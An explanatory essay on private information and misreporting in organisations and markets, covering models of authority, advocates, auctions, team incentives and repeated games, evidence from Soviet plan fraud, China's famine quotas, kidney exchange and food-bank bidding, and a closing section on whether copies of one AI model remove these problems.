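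Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a market cannot spread costly information perfectly and still reward people for gathering it. They do not claim that traders do too little research. The asset pays the same to whoever holds it, as in the takeover where α is 1, so learning more about it may benefit traders even if it does not benefit society.

### A boss who may overrule

Organisations have another reason to limit what those in charge know. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little usually has to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

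Suppose a depot manager can look for a new delivery plan. Most possible plans are harmful, so nobody would adopt one without knowing more about it. Her favourite plan would be worth 100 to her and, on average, 80 to the firm. The firm's best plan would be worth 100 to the firm and, on average, 50 to her. She learns about the plans with probability e, at a personal cost of 62.5e². Head office learns about them independently, with a probability taken as given in the table. If head office has the right to decide, it imposes its own choice when informed and otherwise accepts hers. If she has that right, she chooses her favourite when informed and otherwise takes head office's advice.

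| Chance that head office is informed | Her chance of finding out if head office decides | Firm's average gain if head office decides | Her chance of finding out if she decides | Firm's average gain if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 64.0 | 80% | 64.0 |
| 20% | 64% | 61.0 | 72% | 63.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 66.0 | 60% | 68.0 |
| 90% | 8% | 90.6 | 44% | 85.6 |

A head office that knows the best plan one time in five does worse than one that never knows it, because the manager searches less when head office may overrule her. Giving her the right to decide restores some of her effort, but she then sometimes chooses a plan that suits her better than it suits the firm. When head office nearly always knows the best plan, her search matters little and head office should keep the right to decide.

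Closer supervision has this effect because neither side knows in advance which plan is right. If the superior is checking for something plainly wrong, such as theft, more checking makes the subordinate behave better.

A manager who fears being overruled may also withhold information. Suppose head office knows the best plan 20% of the time, and she has an early fact that would help it learn more. She gets 50 on average when head office is informed, but can expect 64 from her own search when it is not, before counting the cost of searching. She is therefore better off withholding the fact. If she had the right to decide, she would share it, because head office's advice would be useful to her whenever her own search failed.

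As with the lorry's delay, head office will be tempted to break any promise not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further and argue that delegation within a firm can only be informal, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Instead of making a promise, a superior can be too busy to interfere. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior should take on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if everybody's effort stayed the same. The extra subordinates are worth having because the others work harder when they know their superior has less time for each of them. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior could also promise to spend time on leisure, such as golf, but that nobody would believe the promise.

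### Paying for agreement with the boss

Head office could instead pay the manager for good research. If it cannot observe her effort or check the truth, it may have to judge her findings against its own impression. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that such subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions.

Suppose a manager estimates how long the evening lorry should wait, and her bonus depends on how close she gets to the dispatcher's rough estimate. If she does no work, her figure is likely to be far from his, so the bonus gives her a reason to count the parcels. But she may also have heard what he thinks. If that rumour is as good a guide to his estimate as her own count, her best report is halfway between the two. The dispatcher then gets his own opinion mixed with her evidence, and he cannot separate them unless he knows what she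 heard. If she knows his estimate exactly, she will repeat it without counting.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a worker under a well-designed contract will both make the effort and report truthfully. The revelation principle suggests how this could work with the lorry. The dispatcher asks the manager for her own count and for what she has heard of his opinion, calculates the halfway figure himself and bases her bonus on the result. She then gains nothing by lying about either, and a careful count still brings the result closer to his estimate. However, he must know how reliable each source is, or he will calculate the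 wrong figure.

### Opposed advocates

Paying someone according to the decision that follows from her findings creates a different problem. Suppose a firm may move its warehouse north, move it south or leave it where it is. For each direction, a search for a strong reason to move that way costs the searcher 5 and succeeds half the time. If the firm hears of a strong reason for only one direction, it moves the warehouse that way. If it hears of reasons for both or neither, it leaves the warehouse where it is. The firm can see any evidence it is shown, but not how hard anyone has searched, and it can base pay only on the final decision.

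If the firm hires one investigator and pays her a bonus when the warehouse moves, she will search in only one direction. One search leads to a move half the time, and so do two, because a second success cancels the first. Searching in both directions would double her work without raising her chance of a bonus. No other way of tying her pay to the decision helps, because if she makes both searches, the chances of moving north, moving south and staying put are the same as if she tossed a coin and searched in only one direction.

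Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that the two sides of such a question should go to different people. Suppose one advocate gets a bonus of 20 if the warehouse moves north and the other gets 20 if it moves south. Each earns his bonus when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected bonus of 5 just covers the cost of a search, so the firm gets both searches and pays only their cost on average.

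People who already favour one side may need less pay to argue for it. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also reward evidence, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Disagreement can also help inside a committee. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that a more polarised committee acquires more information under a given voting rule. The best committee in that model decides unanimously. One member with a moderate bias casts the decisive vote, and the others, who are extremely opposed to her, provide the information.

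However, advocates have a reason to conceal what they find. If the advocate for the north finds a strong reason to move south, he would lose his bonus by mentioning it. The firm will hear of it only if his opponent finds it too. If the opponent misses it, the firm may move the warehouse north when it should have left it where it was.

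## Does the problem grow or shrink as the group gets larger?

When two depots compete for a truck, either manager can change the outcome by exaggerating, but when a hundred compete, one manager's report matters much less. In a market, this smaller influence makes lying less profitable. But when a group has to pay for something together, or share the reward for joint work, it gives each member less reason to be honest or make an effort.

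### Markets with many traders

Suppose m firms each want to sell a truck and m other firms each want to buy one. They all name a price at the same time, and a broker sets the trading price at the (m + 1)th lowest of the 2m figures. Sellers who asked for less than the trading price sell, and buyers who bid at least that price buy. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied this procedure for traders who each know only their own value for the item.

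A seller has no reason to lie, because he sells only when his figure is below the price, so his figure never sets what he receives. A buyer's bid may set the price, so she gains by bidding slightly less than the truck is worth to her. But she can lose the truck if a rival's figure falls in the gap between her bid and her true value. As the market grows, a gap of any given size is more likely to contain a rival's figure, so she has to bid closer to her true value. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/m.

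When values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one solution to their equations has each buyer bidding m/(m + 1) of her value. The last column of the table compares the resulting gains with those under full information.

| Traders on each side | Buyer's bid as a share of her value | Gains from trade lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0025% |

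The loss falls faster than the misreporting, because a slightly low bid prevents only trades that would have produced little gain. If buyers halve the gap between their bids and their true values, they miss about half as many trades, and each missed trade is worth about half as much. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) showed that this also holds when both buyers and sellers misreport. In any equilibrium of its model, with m traders on each side of the market, misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the loss in proportion to 1/m².

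A market in which everyone is honest can lose more of the possible gains than the auction does. If the broker always sets the price at 50, nobody gains by lying, but the numbers of willing buyers and sellers rarely match. With 100 traders on each side, they differ by about six on average, and the market loses 5% of the possible gains. A working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* shows that the loss under a fixed price generally shrinks at a rate of 1/√m, far slower than under the auction. Satterthwaite and Williams add in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* that no mechanism with voluntary trade and a balanced budget can make the worst-case loss vanish faster than a double auction does.

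The impossibility of fully efficient trade between one buyer and one seller therefore matters mainly in small markets. However, these rates come from a simple model in which each firm trades one truck, cares only about average gains and has a value independent of everyone else's. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) lists later work that extends the convergence results to correlated values and to traders whose values depend on one another's information.

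### A hub that everyone must agree to

Now suppose the owners of several independent depots are deciding whether to build a shared hub, which costs 60 per depot. The hub is worth either 100 or 40 to each depot, with equal probability, and only that depot's owner knows which. The owners have no outside money, and any owner who expects to lose can veto the project. The hub is worth building if at least a third of the depots value it at 100.

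An owner who values the hub at 40 will pay at most 40 for it. An owner who values it at 100 can also claim to value it at 40, and pay no more than the first owner does. She might be deterred only because a low claim makes the hub less likely to be built. With these numbers, the payments can cover the cost only if a claim of 100 makes the hub at least twice as likely to be built as a claim of 40 does.

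With two depots, one owner's claim can exactly double the chance of building the hub. If the owners build it whenever at least one of them claims 100, a claim of 100 makes the hub certain and a claim of 40 leaves an even chance. In a large group, one claim can double the chance only if the group builds the hub rarely, when an unusually large share of owners claim 100.

| Depots | Chance that the hub is worth building | Highest chance of building it by voluntary agreement |
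|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 0.1% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree and the members' values are independent, then under mild conditions the chance that the group makes an efficient "yes" decision tends to zero as the group grows. They also describe a case where this happens even though everybody knows that "yes" is efficient.

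This result depends on the veto. Suppose nobody can refuse, and each owner must pay 60 for the hub if at least a third of them claim to value it at 100. If the group builds the hub, owners who value it at 100 gain 40 and owners who value it at 40 lose 20, so answering truthfully gives each owner the best chance of the outcome she wants. The group makes the efficient decision every time, but whenever it builds the hub, the owners who value it at 40 have to pay more than it is worth to them.

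Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reached a similar conclusion for groups whose members know a lot about their neighbours but little about distant members. Lehrer and Neeman assume that the rules depend on what people report and not on who reports it. Under that assumption, the outcome stops depending on anyone's preferences or information as the group grows. The group either keeps the status quo or forces a change on some members who lose from it.

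Earlier theorists showed that even slight correlation between people's information can let a designer induce honesty by offering bets that pay off only for those who report truthfully. Lehrer and Neeman reply that in a large group the designer would have to know what each member believes about each of the others, which is rarely realistic. They concede that readers who reject this argument may see their result as showing only the limits of anonymous rules.

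Their most striking example is the American oil industry. Economists and producers generally agreed that an oil field yields more if its owners run it as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully unitised. This fits the theory, although other obstacles to agreement could have had the same effect.

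### Ten people sharing the reward for their work

Free-riding can also affect work that nobody can observe. Suppose ten people work on a joint project whose output is the sum of their efforts, and each person's effort e costs her e²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs e, so the efficient effort is 1 each. But if they split the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what her extra effort adds, and she stops at 0.1. Her gain after costs is then 0.095 instead of 0.5. With a hundred members, each supplies a hundredth of the efficient effort, and the group loses 98% of the possible gain.

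Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no way of dividing the whole output among the members can lead to efficient effort. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes on Holmström's proof. If output falls slightly short, nobody knows who was responsible, so each member's pay must fall by the full shortfall to deter whoever it was. With ten members, total pay would have to fall by ten times the shortfall, but if they divide exactly what they produce, it falls only by the shortfall.

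The group can solve this problem by giving some of the output away. Suppose each member receives 0.9 if total output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the others to do their part will supply an effort of 1, because it costs her 0.5 and earns her 0.9. An outside owner keeps what is left over, including the entire output if the group misses its target.

This works because output depends only on effort. If output also depended on health, one member's illness could lose all ten their pay. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that when an employer sees only joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones. It reports that data from a large US household survey fit this prediction.

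### Groups that work together for a long time

People who keep working together can also punish shirking later. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, asked how patient and how well informed a large group must be for this to work. In their model, each of N players chooses an action in every period. Each player's result, such as success or failure at a task, depends partly on that action and partly on chance. The players then see a public signal that depends on everyone's results.

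If tasks failed only when someone shirked, one bit of information could be enough for a group of any size, because a signal showing whether every task succeeded would change if anyone shirked. But if each task fails 1% of the time even when the person does it properly, the chance that all the tasks succeed in a group of 1,000 people is about 1 in 23,000. The signal almost always shows a failure, whether or not a particular person has shirked.

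Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information available to the group by its channel capacity C, the most that one period's signal can reveal on average about everybody's results. Let δ be the weight players give to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. In any equilibrium, the average gain that players forgo by not shirking is at most

κū√(δC/((1 − δ)N))

where ū is the range of a player's possible payoffs in one period and κ depends on how much chance affects the results. Cooperation requires players to forgo such gains, so it fails if (1 − δ)N/C is large. When a group of patient players becomes a hundred times larger, it needs about a hundred times as much information, or players who look about a hundred times as far ahead, to keep this limit from falling.

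The proof relies on chance affecting each player's result independently. A player can influence the signal only as much as it reveals about her result. Because the results are independent, the amounts the signal reveals about each of them add up to at most C, so the average per player is at most C/N. If the same accident hits everyone at once, this argument no longer applies, and the limit need not fall as the group grows. This matters for AI copies that tend to make the same mistakes.

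The result also assumes that each player cares about her own payoff, so it does not imply that a team whose members all want the same thing will stop cooperating as it grows. The limit applies to the average player, so the result does not require equal information about everyone. When one seller has thousands of customers, for example, she may be the only person who needs watching, because only she is tempted to cheat.

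The answer depends on whether the group learns more as it grows. A single figure for total output does not become much more informative when more people contribute to it. But if customers rate every seller separately, the total information grows with the number of sellers, so a larger market need not be harder to police.

Random inspections can also work well. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the group publicly reveals each player's result with a small probability, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is small enough. This condition matches the limit for any kind of monitoring except for the factor log(N), which grows slowly.

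### Why punishing everybody works so badly

A group could instead punish all its members whenever too many tasks fail. Suppose 100 people each succeed 90% of the time if they work and 10% of the time if they shirk, and everyone is fined if fewer than 90 succeed. One person's shirking raises the chance of a fine by about 11 percentage points, so to deter her the fine must be about 9.5 times what she gains by shirking. But even when everybody works, the group is fined 42% of the time, and each member expects to lose about four times that gain.

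With 10,000 people and a target of 9,000 successes, one shirker changes the chance of a fine by only about 1 percentage point. To deter shirking, the fine must be 94 times the gain from it, and each honest member expects to lose 46 times that gain. A lower target would spare honest members most of the fines, but one person's effort would be even less likely to decide whether the group reaches it. Reducing the expected loss to four times the gain would require a fine of more than a trillion times the gain.

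An alternative is to inspect each person 5% of the time and fine only those whose tasks have failed. A fine of 25 times the gain from shirking is enough to deter it, and an honest member expects to lose only an eighth of that gain, however large the group is.

In a repeated game, the punishment is the loss of future cooperation, so it cannot be larger than the value players place on the future. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that incentives that raise or lower everyone's future payoffs together work only if players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), is exponentially large relative to the size of the group. Better monitoring does not help, because the group punishes everyone even when it knows exactly who failed.

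Sugaya and Wolitzky find the same preference for individual sanctions in practice. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers, monitors its members' sales and can search rule-breakers' premises and impound their syrup. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not test their theory on such cases, but they call for experiments that compare individual with collective punishment.

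### How many conversations?

Agents who all want the same thing still have to share what they know. If every pair communicates directly, n agents need n(n − 1)/2 channels. Ten agents need 45, and a hundred need 4,950.

If one of the hundred collects everybody else's reports, 99 channels are enough, but that person has to deal with all of them. Suppose instead that the agents form ten groups of ten, each with a leader, and one of the leaders also heads the whole organisation. There are still 99 channels, but the head deals with only 18 people and the other leaders with ten each. However, information then has to pass through more people, and each leader must decide what to leave out.

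To allocate one truck, each leader passes on only the highest value in her group, so the head compares ten figures instead of a hundred. If the leaders are honest, this is enough to give the truck to the depot that values it most. But a leader who wants the truck for her own depot has a reason to withhold a higher figure reported by someone else in her group. And if the depots have to divide 30 items that are useful only in certain combinations, there may be no such short summary to pass on.

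Often most members do not need to report. Suppose it still costs 5 to find out what the truck is worth to a depot, and the team must decide in advance how many of the hundred depots to check. It should check only three. The truck then yields 76.6 on average, or 61.6 after costs. Checking a fourth depot would raise the average yield by only 4.1, which is less than the 5 it costs.

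## What does the record of firms, planners and markets show?

Private information is hard to study in real organisations, because people who hide facts from one another usually hide them from researchers too. The best evidence comes from cases where court files, census returns or bid records let others work out later what the participants knew or wanted. Several of these cases involved both poor information and misreporting, and it is hard to separate the harm each caused.

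### Soviet managers and next year's target

Soviet planners gave each factory and farm an output target and rewarded its managers for reaching it. The managers knew better than the planners how much they could produce. The planners could learn from past output, but good results then raised the next year's target, which gave managers a reason to hold output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

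Suppose a factory can make 110 tons in a good year and 105 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its target is 100 tons. The director gets a bonus of 30 for reaching the target and 1 more for each extra ton. In a good year he can earn an extra 10 by making 110 tons. But if the planners then raise the target to 110, he will miss it half the time, and his average bonus will fall from 30 to 15 for as long as the target stays there. He does better by making exactly 100 tons every year. The planners then underestimate what the factory can do, even though he has not lied to them.

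Actual bonuses rose just as sharply at 100% of the plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) reports that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan typically lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary. A director therefore had little reason to exceed the plan but a strong reason to claim he had fulfilled it.

Harrison used Soviet archives to study managers who reported goods that did not exist. He had summaries of 59 trials that followed a secret 1946 decree, and files on 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the records give a figure, the false output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

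The false claims also fit the ratchet effect. In the 16 party cases that include the claimed result, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Managers who invented output could have invented more and collected the generous rewards for exceeding the plan, but few did. The rest may have feared a higher target the next year, although a very high claim might also have attracted attention.

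These managers were lying about things that others could check. A customer soon notices if its supplies do not arrive, so a supplier usually needed the customer's help to hide a shortfall. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in western Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms were to deliver in the spring. The state purchasing office paid 680,000 rubles for them. By spring the farms had no potatoes to send, so they bought them back on paper at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, but both they and the purchasing office fulfilled their plans. The workers in eastern Ukraine who should have received the potatoes went without. Checking one side's report against the other's did not help, because both sides gained from the same false figure.

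Local party leaders often took part too, since Moscow judged them by the same figures. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk claimed to have fulfilled its monthly plan two weeks before it did. By the end of September it was 44% short, and the regional party leadership encouraged the director to catch up quietly. The factory then won third prize in a national competition. The prize probably exposed the fraud, because the workers knew the factory had not earned it and began to grumble.

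The average party investigation found five people involved, and the largest found 76. Yet in four out of five cases, the managers received no penalty harsher than reassignment. Harrison suggests that the authorities did not want to lose experienced managers and often preferred a false report to admitting that the plan was impossible.

The province of Riazan shows why that preference was not always foolish. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the country to raise its meat deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million in a few years, and Riazan's party leader promised spectacular results. Officials there and elsewhere slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as if they were complete, and passed the same meat between provinces so that each could count it. One province could make up its shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but the provinces could not all do so at once, and the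 scheme collapsed in a public scandal in 1961. Harrison points out that keeping the promise honestly would have meant slaughtering even more animals and left less meat later. Truthful reports would have helped only if Khrushchev had been willing to lower the target.

The 25% and 22% are averages for serious frauds that were discovered, so they do not measure the general error in Soviet statistics. Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that false reporting was common but usually small. Harrison estimates that minor frauds outnumbered the reported ones by at least a hundred to one, but this depends on an assumed ratio of small to large offences, taken from surveys of misconduct among scientists.

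### Grain quotas that ignored the harvest

A planner who distrusts reports can set quotas in advance and stick to them. A farm then gains nothing this year by misreporting its harvest, but the planner also learns nothing from the people who know how the harvest went. China's government took grain from the countryside this way in the late 1950s, and between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

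Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that in 1959 the countryside had an average of 2,329 calories of food per person per day left after the government took its share. This was nearly three times the 804 calories they considered necessary to prevent deaths from hunger. Rural China as a whole therefore had enough food, but some places had far too little. Death rates during the famine were higher in regions that produced more grain per person.

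Meng and colleagues explain this by how the government set its quotas. It took a larger share from productive regions, leaving each with roughly what its people needed, and it based the quotas on past harvests. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so its figures were usually at least two years old. The table follows their example of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. The government expects a normal harvest four years in five and a harvest 20% smaller one year in five, and it sets quotas that give all three places the same amount on average.

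| | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Quota | Left after a normal harvest | Left after a poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

After a poor harvest, the country has 336 tons of grain and needs only 300, yet people in region A go hungry. Region A grows the most grain but ends up with the least, because it loses more tons than region B when harvests fall 20%, while its quota stays the same.

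To test the explanation, Meng and colleagues estimated what the government would have expected each of 19 provinces to produce and compared this with the actual harvest. They reconstructed production from the weather, the land and the size of the rural population, because officials had falsified harvest figures at the time. During the famine, each kilogram per person that a harvest fell short of expectations left rural people with about 0.7 kilograms less grain each. Mortality was also higher where the shortfall was larger. They checked the geographical pattern against the 1990 census, where unusually few survivors born around the famine is a sign that a county suffered badly. They estimate that the quota system accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths.

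The government had trouble learning about the harvest partly because communication was slow. Roads were poor, and many villages had no telephone or telegraph. Political purges had also removed many of the statisticians, and a committee of about seven people made almost all decisions on quotas.

But the government also had reason to doubt local harvest reports. Local leaders sometimes understated harvests to keep more grain and sometimes overstated them to win promotion. Meng and colleagues suggest that the government may have favoured fixed quotas partly because they made misreporting less useful. The same distrust made true warnings harder to believe. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine, but many other leaders did not believe production had fallen.

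The 32% to 43% therefore cannot be attributed to slow communication alone. It compares what happened with a system in which quotas matched the real harvest everywhere, which the government could have run only with accurate reports. If quotas had followed the reports, local leaders would have had more to gain by understating their harvests. The estimate also includes deaths caused by help arriving late, which Meng and colleagues could not separate from the effect of taking too much grain.

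Other researchers emphasise different causes. Kung and Chen (2011) attribute about 16% of the deaths to politically radical provincial leaders who took more grain. Kasahara and Li (2017) attribute 12% of the excess deaths in 1960 to grain exports. Others point to the priority given to cities, the transfer of farm workers to industry and waste in communal kitchens. The Chinese government blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests. These explanations overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. Exports, for example, increased the amount of grain the government wanted, while the quotas determined which regions had to supply it. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggerated reports could have made the famine worse, but argue that a government able to adjust its quotas after the harvest would have avoided taking too much.

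After the famine, the government kept the quota system but reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. It still knew little about each year's harvest, but its mistakes were less likely to leave a region without enough to eat.

### Missed sales and missing patients

Markets avoid some of these problems because nobody has to report to a planner. But a buyer and a seller can still miss a worthwhile sale, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not show how large such losses are in practice. The losses are hard to measure because an outsider who sees a sale fall through cannot tell whether the buyer valued the object less than the seller did. Larsen notes in *The losses from failed negotiations* that nearly all empirical studies of bargaining assume that people never miss a worthwhile trade.

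Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied used-car dealers who bargain with one another at wholesale auctions in the United States. He estimated what the cars were worth to them and found that 17% to 24% of negotiations failed even though both dealers could have gained. These failures cost the dealers 12% to 23% of the total gains they could have made.

A better bargaining procedure could recover much of this loss, because private information makes only a small part of it unavoidable. Larsen also estimated that under the best possible mechanism, with each dealer knowing only his own value, the dealers would have done nearly as well as with full information. Their actual bargaining fell short of both.

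Private information may still contribute to the rest, because bargainers can settle into habits that are much worse than necessary. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's split-the-difference game, a seller who always asks for 100 and a buyer who always offers 0 are also in equilibrium. They never trade, but neither can gain by changing only their own price.

Withholding information can be as damaging as bargaining too hard. Some patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend as a willing donor, but their blood or tissue types do not match. Two such patient-donor pairs can sometimes exchange donors. National platforms search for exchanges between hospitals, but can match only the pairs that hospitals submit.

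Suppose hospital A has two pairs who could exchange donors with each other. Each could also exchange with a different pair at hospital B, whose two pairs cannot exchange with each other. The platform can arrange four transplants if hospital A submits its pairs, but only two transplants happen if hospital A arranges its own exchange. Hospital A's two patients get their transplants either way, and submitting them takes extra work, so the hospital has no reason to use the platform. The platform would have to reward it for the two additional transplants at hospital B, much as a VCG payment rewards an agent for what she adds for others, perhaps by giving hospital A's other patients higher priority.

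In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues found that hospitals arrange most kidney exchange transplants themselves. They estimate that fixing the market's failures would increase the number of transplants by 30% to 63%. Kidney exchange provides transplants for about 800 American patients a year, according to the NBER's summary of the research, so the increase would be roughly 240 to 500 a year.

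Agarwal and colleagues identify two causes. Platforms do not reward hospitals well enough for submitting patients and donors, and hospitals consider only part of the benefit to their own patients. The second cause does not involve concealment, since a hospital that finds the extra work too expensive may stay off the platform even if it has no wish to keep its easiest matches for itself. The 30% to 63% is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of both problems.

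### Food banks that bid for what they need

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, found a way to use local information without collecting it all. Until 2005 it allocated food to the food banks in turn, using a queue based largely on the number of poor people in each region. The charity knew little about what each food bank was receiving from local donors, according to the American Economic Association. It also could not see their stocks or storage space, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. The charity counted a refused load against a food bank's need even if the food was unsuitable, so food banks had a reason to accept food they could not use. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes a director in Idaho who had a warehouse full of potatoes and kept getting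 more.

The economist Canice Prendergast, who had earlier written the theory of yes men, helped to design a replacement. Prendergast (2017) explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that food banks now bid every day for loads of food. They pay in an internal currency called shares, and food banks in poorer areas receive more shares.

Suppose a load of potatoes is worth 1 to the Idaho food bank and 8 to another that has run out. A load of cereal is worth 10 to Idaho and 6 to the other. If Idaho is first in the queue when the potatoes arrive, it gets the potatoes and the other food bank gets the cereal, for a total value of 7. If they bid, Idaho saves its shares for the cereal and the other food bank gets the potatoes, for a total of 18.

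A bid combines a food bank's knowledge of its stock, local donations, storage space and delivery costs in one number. Feeding America can send a load of food to the right place without knowing the reasons behind the bid, just as tin users in Hayek's example can respond to a higher price without knowing why tin has become scarce.

The currency also discourages exaggeration. If food banks could just ask for what they wanted, each would have a reason to overstate its need for popular food. With shares, a food bank that bids too much for cereal has fewer left to bid for baby formula. The shares serve the same purpose as payments in a mechanism, but they take no money away from feeding people.

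Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also obtained food from closer by, which saved another $16 million a year. Small food banks received 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional value. Annual comparisons before and after a reform cannot rule out every other influence, especially on donations, which rose by more than 100 million pounds.

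The economist Samuel Altmann used a model of the food banks' bids to simulate both systems. He estimates that bidding produces 17.1% more welfare than the queue, roughly equivalent to an extra 50 tons of food a day. A different version of his model gives 32.7%. Both gains are substantial, but the size depends on how the model represents the food banks' needs.

The old system failed mainly because it gave food banks no good way to tell the charity what they needed. The food banks all wanted to feed hungry people, so they were more like a team than Soviet managers were. The reform therefore supports the idea that prices can help even when misreporting is not the main problem. Marketplace reported in November 2025 that the bidding system was still in use.

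### People lie less than the models assume

Most of the models assume that people lie whenever they gain by it. In a common test of this assumption, people roll a die in private and receive more money if they report a higher number. The experimenters cannot tell whether any one person is lying, but they can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. If everyone cared only about money, they would all report the number that pays most.

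In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 experimental studies in economics, psychology and sociology and found that people "lie surprisingly little". They also ran new experiments to distinguish between possible explanations, and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

Such preferences could solve the problem of the two depots. If one manager reports honestly, the other, who values the truck at v, gains v(1 − v/100) on average by claiming 100 instead of v. This gain is never more than 25, so if both managers would rather give up 25 than lie, they will report honestly and the truck will yield the full 66.7 without any payments. A manager who would give up only 10 will still lie whenever the truck is worth between about 11 and 89 to her.

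A group can lose a lot even if most of its members are honest, because one manager who always claims 100 makes both reports in a pair useless. If a quarter of managers do this and the dispatcher cannot tell who they are, both managers in a random pair will be honest only 56% of the time, so the firm will lose 44% of the gain from asking them.

The experiments are also easier to reconcile with the Soviet record if people are more willing to distort the truth slightly than to fabricate. Harrison cites experiments by Mazar and Ariely which suggest that small distortions trouble people little, but larger ones cause psychological discomfort. He also cites surveys of scientists in which 2% admitted to fabricating data and 34% to lesser misconduct, such as leaving out inconvenient results.

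People's honesty can also depend on how an organisation treats them. Soviet managers had large bonuses at stake, saw others falsifying their accounts and were seldom punished severely. Harrison adds that close monitoring may have had mixed effects, because experiments by Schulze and Frank suggest that it deters lying but also weakens people's own motivation to be honest.

A 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found a similar pattern in market economies. Accounting fraud affected 6.6% of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay, 10.5% of firms where such pay made up no more than half of executives' pay, and 15.5% of firms where it made up more than half. The survey does not prove that performance-related pay caused the fraud, since firms that rely on it more may differ in other ways. But it suggests that the small amount of lying in experiments is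 a poor guide to what people will do when their income depends on the figures they report.

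## Does using copies of one AI remove either limit?

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set in training, and on its context, which is the text it is currently working from. A copy is a running instance with the same weights as other instances but its own context and instructions. Suppose the delivery firm replaces both depot managers and the dispatcher with copies of one model. All three can read an order book, because that skill is in the weights, but only the copy at the north depot has read that depot's orders this morning.

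Using copies of one AI therefore does not eliminate private information. It could still remove the reason to misreport that information, or make the information easier to collect, but each claim needs its own argument.

### Four ways to put copies to work

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and merges their answers, for example by a vote. The dispatcher and the two depots fit this description.

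*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a swarm of 45 agents with none in charge. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. Their task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

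A firm staffed by copies is still hypothetical. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned.

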